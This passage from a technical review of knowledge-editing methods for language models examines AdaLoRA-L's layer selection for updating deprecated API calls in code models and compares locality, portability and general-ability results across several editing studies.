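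Edits to ordinary facts give a better comparison. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* tested AdaLoRA on Llama 2 alongside FT-M, a variant of FT-L that trains the same single layer but learns the whole answer in the standard way. Both methods learned practically every edit, so failed edits can't inflate their locality scores. ROME learned 96% to 99% of the edits. The table gives locality in per cent.

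| Dataset | AdaLoRA | FT-M | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiData, recent facts | 56.4 | 64.3 | 54.8 |
| ZsRE | 75.8 | 89.8 | 53.7 |
| WikiBio | 81.3 | 93.4 | 62.7 |
| WikiData, counterfactual | 70.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |

AdaLoRA changed between 19% and 44% of the unrelated answers. FT-M changed fewer on every dataset and had slightly better portability on the three datasets that included a portability test. These results favour editing one layer, but they don't isolate the effect of the number of layers, because FT-M's update also isn't low-rank and goes into an MLP. AdaLoRA-L comes closer to isolating it, because it changes only which layers AdaLoRA may edit.

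### Damage from many edits

Early studies of side effects looked mainly at general ability. *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (Gu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested four editing methods on three models and eight kinds of task, including mathematics and summarization. A single edit with KN, which alters individual MLP neurons, changed less than 1% of the weights in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-1 but reduced its performance to nearly zero on all eight kinds of task. With ROME, the damage built up over successive edits.

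*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that most editing methods preserved a model's general ability for fewer than 20 edits, though a few did so for hundreds. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or a related method, models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters. Neither study included LoRA or AdaLoRA.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, five AdaLoRA edits barely changed Llama 2's benchmark scores. CommonsenseQA fell from 49.6% to 49.4%, and TriviaQA from 45.4% to 45.3%. MMLU didn't fall, but the unedited model scored only 6.9%, far below the 25% that guessing would give, so the score had little room to fall. However, AdaLoRA changed 44% of the locality answers on the dataset of recent facts that these five edits came from.

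AdaLoRA stayed fairly stable for about 100 edits in that study, but its results had dropped sharply by 1,000. It did worse on a much smaller model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, for which *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports an average locality of 7.3% after 100 edits and 7.0% after 500.

A conservative learning rate doesn't prevent this build-up. In *GAIN* (2026), LoRA with a learning rate of 0.0003 caused almost no forgetting after training on one domain of text, but average forgetting, measured by perplexity, reached 10.2% after training on eight domains in a row.

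### Training on all the edits together

The order of training also matters. Editing experiments usually train on one fact until the model has learned it, then move to the next and don't return to earlier ones. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole set repeatedly. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders on 1,000 edits, updating the weights after every example in both cases.

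The table shows their results for AdaLoRA, in per cent. General ability is an average over five benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.

| Model and dataset | Edit success: one at a time | Edit success: together | General ability: unedited | General ability: one at a time | General ability: together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, ZsRE | 3.8 | 90.5 | 57.3 | 44.8 | 49.9 |
| Mistral, ZsRE | 2.5 | 88.5 | 44.8 | 25.4 | 41.3 |
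| Qwen2.5, ZsRE | 3.4 | 90.6 | 58.5 | 53.5 | 51.2 |
| LLaMA-3, CounterFact | 8.4 | 96.3 | 57.3 | 49.9 | 39.3 |
| Mistral, CounterFact | 5.1 | 95.5 | 44.8 | 19.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 8.9 | 97.0 | 58.5 | 41.7 | 53.2 |

When AdaLoRA trained on one fact at a time, later edits overwrote earlier ones. Yang and colleagues measured the same overwriting in FT-M by dividing 1,000 edits into fifths. After all the edits, LLaMA-3 retained 96% of the last fifth but only 51% of the first. These losses are also side effects, because each earlier fact is outside the scope of later edits. The harm to knowledge the model had before editing is probably smaller, since LLaMA-3 kept fewer than 4% of its ZsRE edits but more than three quarters of its general ability.

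Training on all the edits together prevented most of the overwriting, but the average general-ability score rose in four of the six settings, fell in two, and never returned to the unedited level. The largest fall was on LLaMA-3 with CounterFact, from 49.9% to 39.3%. That model now retained 96.3% of its edits instead of 8.4%, so some of the extra damage may come from retaining them.

Models edited with RoseLoRA, which keeps the product of its factors sparse, stayed within about one point of the unedited models' general ability in both orders, but they never learned more than 4.1% of the edits. Yang and colleagues think the method restricts the trainable weights too much.

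Yang and colleagues measured general ability instead of locality because they consider it a more direct and rigorous check. But AdaLoRA changed 44% of locality answers while its benchmark scores moved little, so their results don't show whether training on all the edits together protects the facts closest to the edited ones. Training together also can't reduce the damage from a single edit, because the two training orders are then identical. When new edits keep arriving, the editor has to train again on the accumulated set, though Yang and colleagues point out that it can process them in batches.

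### Which known facts a LoRA adapter loses

Pletenev and colleagues tracked individual facts before and after LoRA training. They put 21,036 questions to Llama 3.1 8B, using ten prompts for each. The model always answered 2,732 of them correctly and never answered 14,373 correctly. They then trained rank-1 adapters in the model's MLPs on some of the facts it never got right, and asked all the questions again.

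The adapters had no trouble learning. They reached 98% to 100% accuracy on the new facts, even with 3,000 of them. The damage to existing knowledge followed a less obvious pattern:

| New facts | Facts that went from always right to never right | Share of the 2,732 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 409 | 15.0% |
| 50 | 392 | 14.3% |
| 100 | 314 | 11.5% |

Training on ten new facts did more harm than training on 100. With only ten, the model began to repeat a few answers to many different questions. It answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times, and the number of different answers it gave fell by half. These overused answers accounted for 29% of the 409 facts lost after training on ten facts, but only 5% of those lost after training on 100.

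By this count, the model lost very little when it learned a single fact, which is further evidence that a low-rank update isn't destructive in itself. But the test is more lenient than EDAPIBench, because Pletenev and colleagues didn't choose the questions for their similarity to the new fact, and the table includes only facts that went from one extreme to the other.

Even the one-fact adapter made the model much less likely to decline questions, an effect these losses don't show. The original model declined to answer 3,189 of the questions, saying, for example, that it couldn't find any information. After training on one fact, it declined only 758, and after training on ten, it declined none. Every training example answered a question directly, so the model presumably learned to answer whatever it was asked.

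Adding known facts to the training set gave mixed results. Adding one per new fact reduced the overall share of answers that got worse in five of six settings. But when Pletenev and colleagues trained on a single new fact, adding ten known facts raised the number of facts lost outright from 5 to 153. Adding ten known facts or paraphrases per new fact also lowered MMLU accuracy significantly.

### Traces on unrelated text

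*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, the study that found a constant shift in narrowly trained models, also tested how well an AI agent could identify the training topic from that shift. The researchers gave the agent words they had decoded from the shift on unrelated text, along with answers the model gave when they amplified the shift. After asking the models five further questions, the agent identified the broad topic in 91% of cases. Agents without this evidence did so in 39%, even with fifty questions.

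The traces came from training on tens of thousands of documents, and ordinary chat training left little or nothing comparable. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the traces substantially, and in Llama 3.2 1B it reduced them to the level of an untrained model.

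## Leaving out shared layers: the AdaLoRA-L method and its results

AdaLoRA can edit the attention modules of every layer, and on EDAPIBench it changed about half of the completions it should have left unchanged. To fix this, Lin and colleagues developed AdaLoRA-L, which trains the same way but edits only a few layers, chosen separately for each library call.

Editing layers that have little influence on the new call may fail to teach it to the model, while editing layers that also matter to unrelated code may change other answers. AdaLoRA-L therefore scores every layer, excludes those that score high for all calls, and edits the highest-scoring layers that remain for the call in question. This recovered most of the lost locality on three code models, and the edits succeeded as often as before. It is less clear whether the excluded layers hold general knowledge, as Lin and colleagues believe.

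### How AdaLoRA-L scores a layer

Scoring starts with a prompt, such as the half-written function svd_basis(points), for which the model still writes the deprecated call. The correct next line calls torch.linalg.svd() and stores what it returns. Lin and colleagues calculate the loss only on the tokens that spell the new call, so that the score doesn't also reflect how the model picks variable names and arguments.

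Backpropagation then gives the gradient of this loss for each editable weight, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. A layer's score is the average squared gradient:

Sᵢ = (1/n) Σⱼ (∂L/∂wᵢⱼ)²

Here L is the loss, wᵢⱼ is the j-th editable weight in layer i, and n is the number of editable weights in that layer. Squaring keeps positive and negative gradients from cancelling. Dividing by n means a layer doesn't score higher just for having more weights. In these experiments AdaLoRA edits only the query and value matrices, so the MLP weights don't count towards the score.

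One prompt could give an unusual result, so Lin and colleagues average each layer's scores over all the benchmark prompts for the same call. Qwen2.5-Coder has 1,401 prompts for 75 calls, or about 19 per call. This gives each layer one score per call.

This averaging gives the method an advantage in the portability test, because that test uses another benchmark prompt for the same call, and that prompt and its correct answer have already helped to choose the layers. The advantage is probably small, since the model doesn't train on that prompt or answer, and a choice of eight layers can't carry much information about any one prompt. But a developer with only one example of a new call would have to rely on a noisier score.

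### Which layers count as shared

Lin and colleagues define shared layers, which they call Common API Layers, as those with high importance across all calls. They don't give a threshold for "high". Instead, they set the number of layers to freeze and the number to edit for each model:

| Model | Total layers | Frozen as shared | Edited for each call | Others left unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 36 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
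| DeepSeek-Coder | 24 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| CodeGemma | 18 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Most of the unedited layers are therefore not shared ones. In Qwen2.5-Coder, 28 of the 36 layers keep their weights, but only eight of those are frozen because they are shared. The other 20 score too low for the call in question.

Setting the number of shared layers doesn't determine which layers they are. The table below uses invented scores to show the method freezing two of six layers and editing one for each call.

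| Layer | torch.linalg.svd | scipy.special.comb | tf.saved_model.load | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 8.7 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 6.7 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 4.3 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

Layers 1 and 2 fit the definition best, because they never score below 6. If they are frozen, the svd edit goes into layer 4, the comb edit into layer 3 and the load edit into layer 5.

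Choosing the layers with the highest averages would freeze layers 1 and 4 instead, because the single score of 15 raises layer 4's average above layer 2's. The svd edit would then go into layer 2, which matters to all three calls, while layer 4, which matters mainly to svd, would stay frozen. The other two edits would stay in the same layers.

Lin and colleagues define "Specific API Layers" as those important only for the target call, but their method selects the top remaining layers for that call, which doesn't ensure that they score low for other calls. In DeepSeek-Coder, each call gets eight of the 16 layers left after freezing. Two calls could have entirely separate sets, but a third would have to share layers with at least one of them. The benchmark has 76 calls for this model, so the overlap must be extensive.

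### What a squared gradient measures

Lin and colleagues treat a high score for every call as a sign that a layer stores general knowledge. What the score measures is sensitivity. Suppose each editable weight in layer i changes by a small random amount of typical size ε, independently of the others. The loss changes by approximately the sum of these amounts multiplied by their gradients, and the expected square of that change is

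ε² Σⱼ (∂L/∂wᵢⱼ)² = ε²nSᵢ

The higher a layer's score, the more a small disturbance in that layer tends to change the loss. If a matrix receives the vector x, and g is the gradient of the loss at its output, the squared gradients of its weights add up to ‖g‖²‖x‖² for that token. This sum is large when x is long or when later layers amplify changes to the output, and neither condition depends on where the model stores a fact.

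In *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same score to decide where to put a LoRA adapter. They added up the squared gradients in each weight matrix, averaged the totals over training examples, and adjusted them for the width of the matrix's input. In Qwen3-8B, the second MLP matrix of layer 6 accounted for 15% to 18% of the total score across 252 matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B, the second MLP matrix of layer 1 scored highest.

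These peaks stayed in the same place across four datasets, covering general instructions, conversation, mathematics and code, and were present before any fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to an input (x in the formula) concentrated in a few channels, combined with a large error signal (g) in the early layers.

By the reasoning behind AdaLoRA-L, a matrix that scores high for every task should be frozen. Zhang and colleagues did the opposite and put their only adapter there. They also tried lower-scoring matrices, one at a time, in Llama 3.1 8B:

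| Matrix with the adapter | Score relative to the highest | MMLU | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second MLP matrix, layer 1 | 1.00 | 64.1 | 63.0 |
| Value matrix, layer 0 | 0.58 | 63.9 | 61.0 |
| Value matrix, layer 1 | 0.52 | 62.4 | 59.6 |
| Value matrix, layer 9 | 0.11 | 59.3 | 57.4 |
| Output matrix, layer 11 | 0.11 | 58.4 | 55.8 |

The model scored 64.2 on MMLU before training. Training the most sensitive matrix left that score almost unchanged, while training either of the two least sensitive ones lowered it by five or six points. If the most sensitive matrices stored general knowledge that training easily damages, training them should have lowered the score more than training the least sensitive ones.

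This isn't a direct test of AdaLoRA-L. The adapters learned whole tasks from about 100,000 examples, the tests measured general ability instead of locality, and the top-scoring matrix was in an MLP, which AdaLoRA-L doesn't edit. The weights in a less sensitive matrix may also have had to change more to learn the same task. Still, the results suggest that it is risky to use a layer's gradients to infer what it stores.

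There may be a simpler reason to avoid sensitive layers. The size of Adam's steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so the same amount of training can change the model's output more in a sensitive layer than in other layers. Freezing the sensitive layer would reduce unwanted changes even if that layer stored no knowledge.

Making the weight changes equally large, relative to the weights, in every layer would test this explanation, but Lin and colleagues did not use such a control. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) used one to study why fine-tuning changes networks most near the output, a pattern found in 189 of 190 ordinary training runs. Among models with 125 to 350 million parameters, those that run attention and the MLP one after the other kept the pattern in 10 of 12 equal-step tests. Models that run the two in parallel kept it only for objectives related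 to ordinary language modelling. In some models, then, much of the pattern came from the size of the steps rather than from where the network does its work.

### Results on three code models

The table gives locality and HumanEval scores as percentages. Lin and colleagues ran each editing method five times on EDAPIBench and reported the median.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder | CodeGemma | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
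| Locality, unedited | 99.3 | 99.5 | 86.4 |
| Locality, AdaLoRA | 49.2 | 51.2 | 55.0 |
| Locality, AdaLoRA-L | 88.1 | 85.8 | 80.0 |
| HumanEval, unedited | 46.9 | 31.1 | 29.9 |
| HumanEval, AdaLoRA | 36.6 | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| HumanEval, AdaLoRA-L | 46.3 | 31.7 | 29.3 |

AdaLoRA-L recovered 72% to 80% of the locality that AdaLoRA lost. The remaining loss was 11 points on Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 on CodeGemma and 6 on DeepSeek-Coder. FT-L still had higher locality on all three models, but it learned fewer edits.

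On HumanEval, AdaLoRA-L scored almost the same as the unedited models. The test has 164 problems, so each is worth about 0.6 points, and AdaLoRA-L's scores differ from the originals by one problem in either direction. AdaLoRA solved 17 fewer problems on Qwen2.5-Coder, 12 fewer on CodeGemma and 6 fewer on DeepSeek-Coder. AdaLoRA-L still had some side effects, which showed up in the locality test but not in HumanEval.

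Restricting the layers did not make the edits less successful, as the results for two of the models show:

| Measure (%) | Qwen2.5-Coder, AdaLoRA | Qwen2.5-Coder, AdaLoRA-L | DeepSeek-Coder, AdaLoRA | DeepSeek-Coder, AdaLoRA-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
| Generalization | 89.5 | 90.8 | 93.9 | 93.0 |
| Portability | 71.4 | 76.3 | 58.0 | 75.3 |
| Portability, whole line correct | 11.7 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 9.5 |

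The first three rows measure only whether the model wrote the new call. In the portability test, AdaLoRA-L usually got the call right but seldom reproduced the whole line. Some of the lines that didn't match may still work, because code can differ from the reference line and be correct. But a model can learn that torch.linalg.svd() is the current function without learning how to use it in an unfamiliar program.

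An earlier version of the paper, which tested StarCoder2 instead of CodeGemma, reported much lower locality:

| Model | Unedited | AdaLoRA | AdaLoRA-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 96.8 | 5.8 | 54.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 51.2 | 8.8 | 36.1 |
| StarCoder2 | 91.8 | 24.5 | 32.7 |

Even the unedited models have different scores in the two versions, so Lin and colleagues evidently changed how they measured locality. AdaLoRA-L beats AdaLoRA in both, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The benefit also seems to depend on the model. By the earlier measure, AdaLoRA-L recovered 53% of the lost locality on Qwen2.5-Coder and 64% on DeepSeek-Coder, but only 12% on StarCoder2.

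In the earlier version, AdaLoRA-L's results also varied between libraries. On DeepSeek-Coder, locality was 33.6% for PyTorch edits and 45.0% for TensorFlow edits. Average portability across the three models ranged from 66.2% for SciPy to 80.4% for TensorFlow.

Another test compared calls deprecated before DeepSeek-Coder's training data ended with calls deprecated afterwards. Portability was slightly lower for the later group, and the other measures were about the same. Lin and colleagues suggest that the later calls had appeared in the training data only as valid code, so the model's tendency to use them was harder to change. The later group had only six calls and 38 prompts, too few to support a strong conclusion.

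In the earlier version, AdaLoRA-L took an average of 3.8 seconds per edit, compared with 5.1 for AdaLoRA. It trains far fewer matrices, but every training pass still runs through the whole model. Scoring the layers took another 52 to 189 seconds, depending on the model, but only had to be done once. AdaLoRA-L saves 1.3 seconds per edit, so it takes roughly 40 to 145 edits to make up for the scoring time.

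### Leaving out shared layers or just editing fewer

AdaLoRA-L edits fewer layers than AdaLoRA and leaves out the ones that score high for every call. In Qwen2.5-Coder, it edits eight layers instead of 36, which might have improved locality whichever eight were chosen. Lin and colleagues ran two experiments that help separate the effect of editing fewer layers from the effect of leaving out the shared ones.

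In the first experiment, they kept the number of edited layers fixed and froze between zero and 12 shared layers. With none frozen, the edit goes into the layers that score highest for the call, even if they also score high for every other call. Freezing another of those layers means the edit has to use a lower-ranked one instead.

Locality improved as more layers were frozen, although the trend was less clear in StarCoder2. Edit success and generalization hardly changed. The number of edited layers stayed the same, so the improvement must come from which layers were edited, and this is the best evidence that the selection matters.

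The results don't show why leaving out the shared layers improves locality. Freezing these layers keeps the edit away from any general knowledge they hold, but it also moves the edit into less sensitive layers, where the same training should change the output less. Either effect should improve locality. The layers' position in the network could also matter, if the shared ones are mostly close together.

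In the second experiment, Lin and colleagues kept the number of frozen layers fixed and edited between one and ten others. As they edited more layers, edit success, generalization and portability rose, but locality fell, meaning that more unrelated answers changed.

Edit success also fell when fewer layers were edited, so part of the gain in locality probably came from weaker edits. The gain therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier argument that concentrating an edit in fewer layers doesn't by itself reduce harm, because that argument assumed that the total change to the edited answer stayed the same.

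Both differences therefore seem to contribute to AdaLoRA-L's advantage. On Qwen2.5-Coder, the 39-point gain in locality can't be credited entirely to leaving out shared layers, because AdaLoRA-L also left 20 other layers unedited. The right baseline edits the eight highest-scoring layers, whether or not they are shared. Its gain over AdaLoRA comes from editing fewer layers, and any further gain from AdaLoRA-L comes from leaving out the shared ones.

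### Why portability falls but still ends above AdaLoRA's

Portability fell as Lin and colleagues froze more shared layers. Yet AdaLoRA-L, which freezes these layers, had better portability than AdaLoRA. Both results could hold if editing fewer layers improves portability by more than freezing the shared ones reduces it.

On DeepSeek-Coder, AdaLoRA edited all 24 layers and reached 58.0% portability, while AdaLoRA-L edited eight layers, with eight others frozen, and reached 75.3%. Since freezing lowers portability, editing eight layers with none frozen should have scored above 75.3%, so cutting the edited layers from 24 to eight must have raised portability by more than 17 points. Freezing the shared layers then removed some of that gain.

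The second experiment seems to contradict this, because portability rose as the number of edited layers went from one to ten. Both results can be true if portability peaks at some intermediate number of layers. An edit to very few layers may be too weak to affect a different program, while an edit to all layers may damage the model's ability to understand that program. AdaLoRA's lower HumanEval scores suggest such damage.

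Lin and colleagues have a different explanation for why freezing hurts portability. They think the model needs more general knowledge to handle portability prompts, because these differ from the edited prompt in both wording and purpose. But a frozen layer keeps the knowledge it had, so freezing can't remove it.

A more likely explanation is that an edit to a shared layer affects more kinds of code. If a layer helps the model process both svd_basis(points) and a PCA routine, changing it to correct svd_basis(points) is likely to affect how the model handles the PCA routine too. The change is also more likely to affect code that needs neither the old call nor the new one. Freezing shared layers would therefore both lower portability and raise locality, as happened in the experiment.

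### Missing comparisons

Lin and colleagues did not compare their chosen layers with the same number of randomly chosen ones. Their first experiment shows that freezing high-scoring layers helps, but not that the score is needed to pick the layers to edit. Eight random layers, drawn from those left after freezing, might have worked nearly as well. Drawing eight from the whole model would show how much locality comes just from editing fewer layers. For a fair comparison, every version would need to reach the same edit success, because weaker edits tend to have better locality.

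Lin and colleagues also chose the numbers of frozen and edited layers after seeing how those numbers affected the benchmark results. The competing methods kept settings from earlier work. Lin and colleagues say that tuning those settings made little difference to edit success, generalization or portability, but they don't mention locality, the measure that AdaLoRA-L was meant to improve. Choosing the numbers of layers on one set of calls and testing them on another would give a more reliable estimate.

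The experiments also did not test how edits accumulate. A new library version can deprecate many functions at once, so a developer would want to correct them all in the same model. Different calls have many target-specific layers in common, so later edits would often change layers that earlier ones had already changed. Freezing the shared layers would not prevent later edits from overwriting earlier ones.

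The tests also included models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, but none larger. Larger models usually have more layers, so anyone applying the method to one would have to choose again how many layers to freeze and how many to edit. "Shared" also has a narrow meaning here, because Lin and colleagues identified the layers from library calls alone, and more of the prompts involved PyTorch than any other library. The shared layers may have little to do with a model's knowledge of geography, for example, and may not include the layers that matter for it.

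### Correcting the output instead

A deprecated call can also be corrected after the model writes it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected the pairs of calls that EDAPIBench uses and proposed ReplaceAPI, which does not change the model's weights. The model first completes the line, and a program checks the result against a list of deprecated calls. If the program finds one, it deletes the call and everything after it, inserts the new name, and has the model continue from there.

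For example, the model might generate "meta_graph_def = tf.saved_model.loader.load(...)". ReplaceAPI keeps the part before the call, adds tf.saved_model.load, and leaves the model to supply the arguments. CodeGen-2b instead extended the function name and wrongly produced tf.saved_model.load_meta_graph_def().

Across six open models, ReplaceAPI produced the new call in 85.2% to 99.6% of cases. Only 30.8% to 48.1% of the completed lines matched the reference, even though Wang and colleagues ignored the names given to returned values. Some lines had the wrong arguments, and in others the start of the line, which the model had written for the old function, did not fit the values the new function returns.

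ReplaceAPI avoids the side effects of weight editing. It leaves a completion unchanged if it contains no listed call, and adding another pair to the list can't make the model forget an earlier one. But the program has to check the whole completion before showing it, so users can't see the code as the model writes it. Each correction also requires running the model again.

The method requires control over how the model generates text, so Wang and colleagues could not use it with GPT-3.5. They instead used InsertPrompt, which adds a code comment telling the model to use the new call. GPT-3.5 then used the new call in 97.2% of cases, but only 20.5% of its lines matched the reference.

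Lin and colleagues found that AdaLoRA-L did better than ReplaceAPI on edit success, generalization and correct arguments. Much of this advantage may come from training on the test prompts. DeepSeek-Coder edited with AdaLoRA-L reproduced the whole line for 89.7% of the edited prompts, after training on each of those lines 30 times. For other programs that needed the same call, it wrote the new call in 75.3% of cases and the whole line in 9.5%.

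In Wang and colleagues' tests, ReplaceAPI reached 99.6% and 31.7% on a DeepSeek-Coder model of the same size, without training on any correct lines. The two studies used different prompts and slightly different definitions of a matching line, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that AdaLoRA-L's advantage may not extend to programs that differ from the edited one. Lin and colleagues recommend ReplaceAPI when the correct function name matters more than correct arguments or a smooth user experience.

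## Where in the network an edit does least harm

AdaLoRA-L picks layers by their gradient scores, so Lin and colleagues' results don't show whether edits do less harm at some depths than at others. Several studies have tested this by choosing the layers in advance and comparing results. In most of them, an edit confined to a few layers, or to a single matrix, did less damage than one spread through the whole network, but the model was also worse at applying what it had learned to new contexts. The best depth varied with the model and what it was learning.

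### Early, middle and late layers

In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) put LoRA adapters in either all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B or only eight early, middle or late layers. They taught the model 25 invented facts, such as that the capital of Norvessa is Lumo, with eight training examples per fact.

They scored the results on three measures. Acquisition is accuracy on direct and reworded questions, so it combines edit success and generalization. Transfer is accuracy on less direct questions, such as one about Norvessa's seat of government. Boundedness is how often the model withholds the fact where it doesn't apply. For example, it should answer no when asked whether Norvessa's capital is Merin.

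| Layers with adapters | Acquisition (%) | Transfer (%) | Boundedness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 89.6 | 82.0 | 33.3 |
| Early | 32.4 | 20.4 | 37.6 |
| Middle | 38.0 | 35.3 | 46.9 |
| Late | 52.1 | 63.1 | 57.1 |

With adapters only in the late layers, the model omitted the fact 23.8 percentage points more often than with adapters in every layer. The original model still scored far higher on boundedness, at 99.3%, because it had no facts about Norvessa to misapply.

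The late adapters learned only about half of what they were trained on, so their boundedness might just reflect weaker learning. In Ramnauth and Scassellati's preliminary runs, the all-layer adapter was trained on four examples per fact instead of eight and reached 58.4% acquisition, not far from the late layers' 52.1%. But its transfer was 48.7% and its boundedness only 30.7%, both well below the late layers' scores. This comparison is rough because the two adapters were trained on different amounts of data, but it suggests that weak learning doesn't explain the whole difference.

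The early layers look much worse by the same check. After training on two examples per fact, the all-layer adapter had the same acquisition as the early-layer adapter (32.4%), almost the same transfer, and boundedness of 29.3%. Confining the edit to early layers therefore gave little protection relative to the learning lost.

### Matching the number of parameters

Every adapter used rank 8 at each layer it modified, so the all-layer adapter had four times as many parameters as the eight-layer adapters. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested whether this explained the results by raising the rank of the eight-layer adapters to 32 and, in a separate control, cutting the rank of the all-layer adapter to 2.

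Quadrupling the late adapter's rank did not improve its acquisition, which was slightly lower than before at 50.1%, so a shortage of parameters was not limiting it. The all-layer adapter lost very little at rank 2, with 87.2% acquisition and 86.0% transfer. Its boundedness rose to 40.9%, though this varied a lot between runs. The late layers' advantage in boundedness over an all-layer adapter of the same size was therefore 16 points instead of 24.

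### Other kinds of learning and other models

Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the main experiment with four other kinds of learning. The table compares the all-layer adapter with whichever eight-layer adapter had the highest boundedness. Each cell gives transfer, then boundedness, in per cent.

| What the model learned | All layers | Most bounded region |
|---|---|---|
| A new word, such as "daxel" for bird | 84.9 / 39.7 | Early: 40.6 / 68.0 |
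| A fact | 82.0 / 33.3 | Late: 63.1 / 57.1 |
| When to ask for missing information | 94.2 / 89.6 | Middle: 90.4 / 85.8 |
| A cause and its effect | 80.2 / 50.0 | Middle: 68.0 / 50.0 |
| The steps of a procedure | 68.7 / 75.1 | Late: 58.7 / 82.0 |

Restricting edits to selected layers reduced transfer in all five cases but raised boundedness in only three. For procedures, some of the gain came from the late adapter labeling procedures incomplete too readily. It mislabeled 8.3% of completed procedures this way, while the all-layer adapter mislabeled none.

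They then tested whether the main differences between regions also appeared in Mistral, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 models. For facts, late layers transferred better than early ones in all five model families, by between 8 points in Gemma and 63 in OLMo. The five differences they retested did not include the late layers' gain in boundedness over all layers, the result most relevant to side effects. Model family also accounted for more of the variation between results (34%) than the kind of learning (25%), so the best region in one model may not be the best in another.

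Boundedness is also narrower than locality. It tests whether the model misapplies what it learned to similar prompts, but not whether it still answers unrelated questions correctly, such as what the capital of France is. Ramnauth and Scassellati did not test the adapted models on unrelated benchmarks, and they acknowledge that localization might redistribute the collateral changes rather than reduce them.

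In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite pattern for facts in the same Llama model. They applied LoRA to either the first 16 layers or the last 16 and trained it on CounterFact edits. The first 16 generally learned more of the edits, and sometimes did better than all 32, while the last 16 ran out of capacity sooner.

Back and colleagues' "early" half includes some middle layers, but this doesn't explain the conflicting results, because Ramnauth and Scassellati's middle layers also did worse than the late ones. The type of fact being edited may explain more of the difference. CounterFact edits replace something the model has already learned, while Norvessa is a country that wasn't in its training data. CounterFact's usual measure of edit success is also more lenient, since the new answer only has to become more probable than the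 old one. Back and colleagues did not measure locality in this comparison, so it's unclear which half would have caused fewer side effects.

### Testing 160 locations in one model

Yang and colleagues ran a much finer search. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3 8B on 1,000 ZsRE edits at each of 160 locations, starting from the original model every time. In each of the 32 layers, they tried the whole layer, all its attention matrices, its whole MLP, the MLP's up-projection (the matrix that widens the vector) and its down-projection (the matrix that returns it to its original width). They ran similar searches in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

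Edits almost always succeeded at nearly every location, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the edited layer held the old answer.

The locations differed more in how well the edits generalized and how much general ability the models kept. Generalization was highest in early layers (about 3 to 8), with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. General ability also peaked in early and later layers, but the later peak was higher. Training a whole layer or a whole MLP made edits generalize better than training a single MLP matrix, but preserved less general ability.

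Yang and colleagues gave priority to general ability and chose these locations:

| Model | Chosen location |
|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | Down-projection, layer 22 |
| Mistral 7B | All of layer 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Down-projection, layer 6 |

They recommend the down-projection in a later layer as a default, though only one of their three choices fits that description. In Qwen2.5, later layers also worked well but were not the best.

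This method, called LocFT-BF, edits a single matrix but does not restrict the update to low rank. In LLaMA-3 8B, the down-projection matrix is 4,096 by 14,336, so training can adjust about 59 million numbers independently. A rank-8 LoRA update to the same matrix would have 147,456 trainable parameters. The results show that one matrix can hold thousands of edits, but they do not show that a low-rank change to it could hold that many.

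There is some reason to doubt that low-rank edits at one location would work. Back and colleagues found that a LoRA adapter can hold a limited number of facts before its accuracy drops, and that this limit is lower at lower ranks. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports a test closer to a low-rank version of LocFT-BF, with an adapter in a single down-projection. The researchers tried six layers and three learning rates, then used the best combination on three bodies of specialist text. The model learned something from each, but less than it did with adapters throughout the network. Learning from these texts was harder than memorizing short answers, so the result doesn't rule out low-rank edits at one location.

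### One location compared with the whole model

Yang and colleagues also compared training at the chosen locations with training every weight, using the same training software for both. The table shows the results after 3,000 edits, in per cent. Edit success was at least 95% throughout.

| Model and dataset | Generalization: all weights | Generalization: one location | General ability: unedited | General ability: all weights | General ability: one location |
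|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3, ZsRE | 87.6 | 79.1 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 56.0 |
| Mistral, ZsRE | 87.4 | 71.4 | 44.8 | 16.1 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5, ZsRE | 84.7 | 75.7 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| LLaMA-3, CounterFact | 95.1 | 71.5 | 57.3 | 31.5 | 56.6 |
| Mistral, CounterFact | 95.7 | 58.6 | 44.8 | 15.6 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5, CounterFact | 76.2 | 41.8 | 58.5 | 53.5 | 59.3 |

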